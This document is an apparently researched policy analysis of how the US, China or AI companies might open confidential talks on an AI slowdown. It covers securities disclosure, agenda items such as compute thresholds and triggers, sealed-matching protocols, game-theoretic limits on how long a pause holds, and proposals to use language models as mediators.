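| Sponsored agreement under the Defense Production Act | Conduct that follows the agreement, including from private suits | Limited, because of public notice and official records |

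None of these gives companies what diplomats had in Oman, where the talks were secret and the participants faced no lawsuit for holding them. The closest substitute would be for an official to ask each company separately what delay it would accept, and to keep its answer from the others. The companies would not exchange plans, and the government could propose a rule if their answers were compatible. This would work only if the administration wanted to ask and each company trusted the official with its plans, and it would be slower than a direct conversation.

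### What listed companies would have to disclose

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026) warned investors that the company's safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from the filing that Anthropic will pace development only if the whole industry does.

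A rival could learn this from the filing without speaking to anyone at Anthropic. But a statement to investors can also serve as an offer to a competitor, as in the Valassis case, so a warning about risk is safer than a promise to slow down if others do.

Under American securities law, a listed company generally does not have to disclose every private conversation, but what it tells investors must not be misleading. It usually has to report a major agreement outside its ordinary business within four business days of signing. A company could therefore probably keep a first exploratory talk out of its filings, but it would have much more trouble hiding an agreement to delay its most important product.

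## What a first confidential talk about an AI slowdown would have to cover

Two rival governments or companies may both say they favour a slowdown but mean different things by it. Their first talk would therefore have to cover what to limit, what would trigger the limit, how long it would last, how each side would check the other's compliance, and how the limit would end.

Several published proposals answer these questions. Alaga and Schuett proposed an early one in 2023, a coordinated pause triggered by a failed safety test. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, potentially for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely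 result of the current AI race.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a scenario called Plan A. Its announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. In the timetable that the economist Gan summarises in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

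An envoy can ask what his counterpart thinks of somebody else's draft without proposing anything himself. But he should choose the draft carefully. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warns that China may see deals like Plan A as a covert way to contain its rise.

### The agenda

| Subject | What the sides can explore without commitment | What an answer may give away |
|---|---|---|
| What to limit | Which activities each side finds most dangerous | The size of the next training run, or how far AI already speeds up a developer's research |
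| Trigger | Which tests or incidents would worry both | Whether a model has already failed such a test |
| Length | Whether each side is thinking of weeks, months or years | The longest delay a side can afford, and so how large it thinks its lead is |
| Checking | Which inspection methods could work in an ordinary commercial data centre | The number and location of chips, especially military ones |
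| Ending | How much notice a party should give before it withdraws | How quickly a side could restart |

Computing power is the easiest to limit because inspectors can count chips. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

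But a fixed limit on computing power soon becomes outdated. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A dangerous model that needs ten times the legal limit today would fit under it in a little over two years at the lower rate, or about seven months at the higher rate. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well, and inspectors would have to rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance.

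Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, describes a ceiling on capability that both governments raise at the same rate. Such a ceiling does not become outdated as algorithms improve, but it has the same measurement problem as the ceiling OpenAI proposed.

The sides could also limit the use of new models to build their successors, as Anthropic has done with its 14-day wait. Barnett points out that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress while running on far fewer chips than it took to train. A limit on training would not prevent this. Using models for AI research may be the most important activity to discuss, but a developer that discussed it honestly would reveal to a rival how much its own models already help it.

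A calendar date is the simplest trigger and reveals the least. A failed test, as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, is more closely tied to the danger, but a developer that reports one also tells its rivals what its model can do. Governments could also postpone the choice. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that they first build the legal and technical means to halt AI development, an "off switch", and decide later whether to use it. A government could discuss building one without admitting that it wanted a slowdown.

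Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how long a limit should last and how it should end. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has done its job. They mostly deal with a country leaving early. He recommends a fixed term, during which a new organisation works out when development could safely resume. A fixed term is easy to verify, but developers who expect it to expire will prepare to restart. Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long to construct.

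To check compliance, Plan A relies on controlling new chips, searching for existing ones, and letting each side's auditors into the other's data centres. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Some of the monitoring technology would take a year or two to prepare. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists equipment that would let chips run finished models but not train new ones, and privacy-preserving ways to audit AI.

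Engineers from both sides could work on these tools before either government promised anything, as scientists did at the 1958 conference on detecting nuclear tests. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that early research can reduce the cost of a later agreement and the security concerns about it. Harack also expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons, which is a good reason to leave weapons out of a first talk about the pace of AI development.

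The two sides would also need a way to settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, describes an episode from the plan's scenario in which a Chinese company discovers a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until Xi gives way. The critic argues that governments would not accept such an intrusive agreement without knowing how it would resolve disagreements. In reply, the Plan A side says that the group debated how much structure to impose, and that even muddling through would be better than the present situation. The outcome may indeed be better, but an envoy would still need an answer if the other side asked who would decide.

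### The disclosure problem

Each side has to hint at how close it is to a threshold in order to discuss it, which gives the other side valuable information even if they never meet again. Suppose an American official asks whether China would accept a ban, starting in six months, on training runs ten times larger than any known today. The Chinese official can infer that American developers either do not need such a run soon or have secretly finished one. If he asks to delay the start by three months, the American may conclude that a large Chinese run is due in those three months.

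They could reduce the problem by agreeing on a rule before anyone mentions a number. The limit could be the largest training run that either side had completed by a certain date, with both sides declaring their figures at the same moment. Each would then have a reason to overstate its figure, so inspectors would need to see records. They could also discuss a limit that both sides passed long ago. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the maximum training compute that Scher and colleagues propose, so discussing their limit would reveal little about anyone's current work. But such a low limit would require much more restraint, and a refusal would not show whether the rival might accept a higher one.

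Thresholds are also sensitive because they affect who is ahead when the limit takes effect. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by offering it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. If a deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better inspection would not remove this conflict. An envoy should therefore try to find out early whether the other side cares more about safety or about its relative position.

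### Sealed matching

A mediator could let each side answer a question without showing its answer to the other. For example, each government could send a sealed yes or no on whether it would delay its next frontier training run by 60 days if its rival did the same. The mediator would announce only whether both said yes.

| A's answer | B's answer | Announcement | What A learns | What B learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
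| Yes | Yes | Match | B said yes | A said yes |
| Yes | No | No match | B said no | Nothing |
| No | Yes | No match | Nothing | A said no |
| No | No | No match | Nothing | Nothing |

This protects a willing side from embarrassment, since a rival that answered no can't tell whether the other side was interested. It also removes most of the loss, in the earlier inequality, from showing eagerness to an unwilling rival. With more than two participants, it hides who refused. If six companies took part and there was no match, a company that had answered yes would learn only that at least one of the other five had not.

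The weakness is that a government that intends to race can lie, answering yes just to learn what its rival would do. The more common such lies are, the less a match should raise either side's confidence in the other. Suppose A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is willing, and that a willing B always says yes. If an unwilling B would lie a quarter of the time, a match raises A's estimate to 73 per cent (0.4 ÷ 0.55). If it would lie half the time, the estimate rises to 57 per cent, and if it would always lie, the estimate stays at 40 per cent. In the assurance game, where slowing down is worthwhile if the chance that the rival is willing exceeds 50 per cent, the procedure helps A only if an unwilling B would lie less than two-thirds of the time.

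Repeated questions make probing easier. If the longest delay B would accept is a whole number of weeks from 0 to 15, A can find it exactly with four well-chosen questions by answering yes each time. If each side instead submitted its maximum and the mediator announced the shorter one, A could learn B's limit by submitting an absurdly long delay. The sides should therefore agree in advance on one question, or very few.

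The two sides could also discourage a false yes. Before answering, each could deposit a declaration of its computing power, which the mediator would exchange only if both said yes. A liar would then have to give up real information to learn that its rival was willing. But a sincere side would run the same risk, and someone would have to verify the declarations.

Cryptography can replace the mediator, so that neither side has to trust a go-between. Secure computation lets two parties calculate an answer together while keeping their inputs secret. Andrew Yao, one of the scientists who agreed on the Beijing red lines in 2024, posed a famous version of the problem in 1982, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The method does not prevent probing, because the announced result still reveals the rival's answer. Between companies, a match could also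 become evidence of an unlawful agreement.

### AI models as mediators

A yes-or-no question leaves out the conditions that negotiators care about. A developer might accept a pause only if it could continue safety research, or only if a particular competitor joined. One proposal is for each side to describe its position in ordinary language to a large language model, which would look for a deal both could accept. The model would run inside a trusted execution environment, hardware designed to hide a program's data even from the computer's owner and to prove which program is running. If the model found no deal, the system would delete everything.

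The proposal is only a sketch that its supporters have not tested. Language models have biases, so a model might favour one side in ways that neither could detect. A party could exaggerate its demands or write its submission to manipulate the model. The parties could use several models and require them to agree, but most capable models come from the companies and countries whose interests are at stake. The parties would also have to trust the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware.

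A more informative result also reveals more about each side. If the model outputs the minimum terms of a deal, each side can work out part of the other's position. If it also outputs how close they came, a side that is probing learns something even from a failure. The simple match seems better for a first contact because both sides can see in advance exactly what it could reveal.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

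A pause in training does not stop companies from installing more chips. Gan shows why this matters, using a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. If the leader stops, there is less and less to pick up, so the follower needs longer than six months to catch up. With constant research speed, the time is

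T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

where G is the gap, a is the follower's own research speed, and δ is the share of the gap that borrowed ideas close each month. In Gan's main example the follower needs 12 months. A leader that merely slows down can stay ahead indefinitely only if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research.

If both sides agree to stop, the gap stays the same, but computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore catches up faster, leaving the other side less time to discover it and restart its own.

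Gan then asks when both sides would voluntarily keep the agreement. In his example, each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race, while a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. If the other side discovers the advance in time, it restarts and both get 1. With a chance p of timely discovery, cheating does not pay if

2.5 ≥ p + 3.2(1 − p)

or if p is at least about 32 per cent. The less time there is, the more monitoring this requires. Monitoring that finds a cheat at an average rate of m times a month costs each side 27m, and the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay for a rate above about 0.056.

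| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring rate needed | Will both sides pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement can last until month 18.9, when the follower needs just under seven months to catch up. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, but if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up from the outset, so no agreement would hold at the original monitoring cost. Committing both sides to the same safety research makes the pause more valuable and lets the agreement last until month 25.5.

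Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs, fixed the leader's response window at 12 months, and assumed that the other side could restart at once, so these dates are not forecasts. If restarting takes two months, the limit falls to month 10.9. The threat to restart must also be believable, which it is not for the first six months under the much higher catastrophe risks in the underlying scenario. Even when an agreement is possible, both sides racing remains an equilibrium. The general argument is stronger than any of the dates because it depends only on growing computing power and a fixed gap.

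*Plan A* is much more optimistic about time. According to Astral Codex Ten, it calculates that a project using the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, whereas Gan's follower secretly runs its normal research programme and has only to overtake a frozen rival. The time available therefore depends heavily on whether inspectors can keep most chips away from a secret project. Even if they can, the chips in monitored data centres would be available if the agreement collapsed. *Additional research for Plan A* cites Tom Davidson's description of this computing power as "dry tinder", and suggests limiting computing power itself.

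Gan's clock starts only with the pause, but soundings held while both sides are still training may also have little time. In the scenario he uses, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and half of that progress comes in the last three months. The Americans and Iranians took more than 16 months to get from their first meeting in Oman to an interim agreement.

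The time limit matters directly if the parties stop first and negotiate afterwards. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes this order in Plan A, where a temporary halt to all training comes before a long negotiation over permanent rules. Iran and the six powers took about 20 months to turn their interim freeze into a full agreement, slightly longer than the limit in Gan's main example. But Iran had also agreed not to add centrifuges at Natanz, so its capacity to break out grew much less. Negotiators of an AI slowdown who wanted that much time would also need to limit new chips, or set review dates at which inspections become stricter.

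### Talks as cover for racing ahead

A government or company that intends to race may still want to talk. Kimmel notes the complaint that drawn-out negotiations can delay any change to the status quo, and accepts that both Washington and Beijing may have reasons to talk without acting. For example, they might want to look responsible or put off binding rules.

The AI Futures Project argues that a covert project under Plan A would have less than a 10 per cent chance of staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win. A reader replied on its blog that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China would gain by signing and continuing in secret even if its project never won. This is a real gap in the argument, although China would also risk discovery and a renewed race against a country with more chips.

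Even a sincere private approach could speed up the race for a while, because the rival would learn early that a limit may be coming. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, much as the nuclear powers rushed through tests before the 1958 moratorium.

One answer is to exchange information in small steps. Kimmel recommends starting with low-stakes sharing about risks and incidents, then moving to closer technical and political cooperation. If each side discloses one item at a time and stops when the other does, a side that cheats can gain only one item more than it gives. This works well for incident reports and test methods, but less well for the size of a secret data centre, because that one item may be what the rival wanted.

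The sides could also make visible sacrifices while they talk. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary sacrifices would distinguish honest governments from patient, aggressive ones, which could make the same sacrifices and break the promise later. They have more hope for measures that change what a government would gain by cheating. Barnett describes a drastic example: states switch off their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. If both sides switched off some of their chips during the talks, both would lose money and research time by stalling.

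Plan A goes further, with an idea that no envoy could usefully raise first. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, each country could hold a kill switch for any computing power the other adds after the deal. New data centres could also be built in third countries, where a rival could destroy them with less risk of war. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a government might use such powers for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a dangerous AI advance is much harder to recognise than a missile launch.

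A matched delay of a few weeks is more realistic, provided someone can check the original training schedules. But it could expose the channel, because staff, investors and foreign intelligence agencies may notice when two rivals stop at the same time. So the first meeting would probably have to come before any visible step. The envoys could use it to set a date by which both sides must delay something or end the talks.
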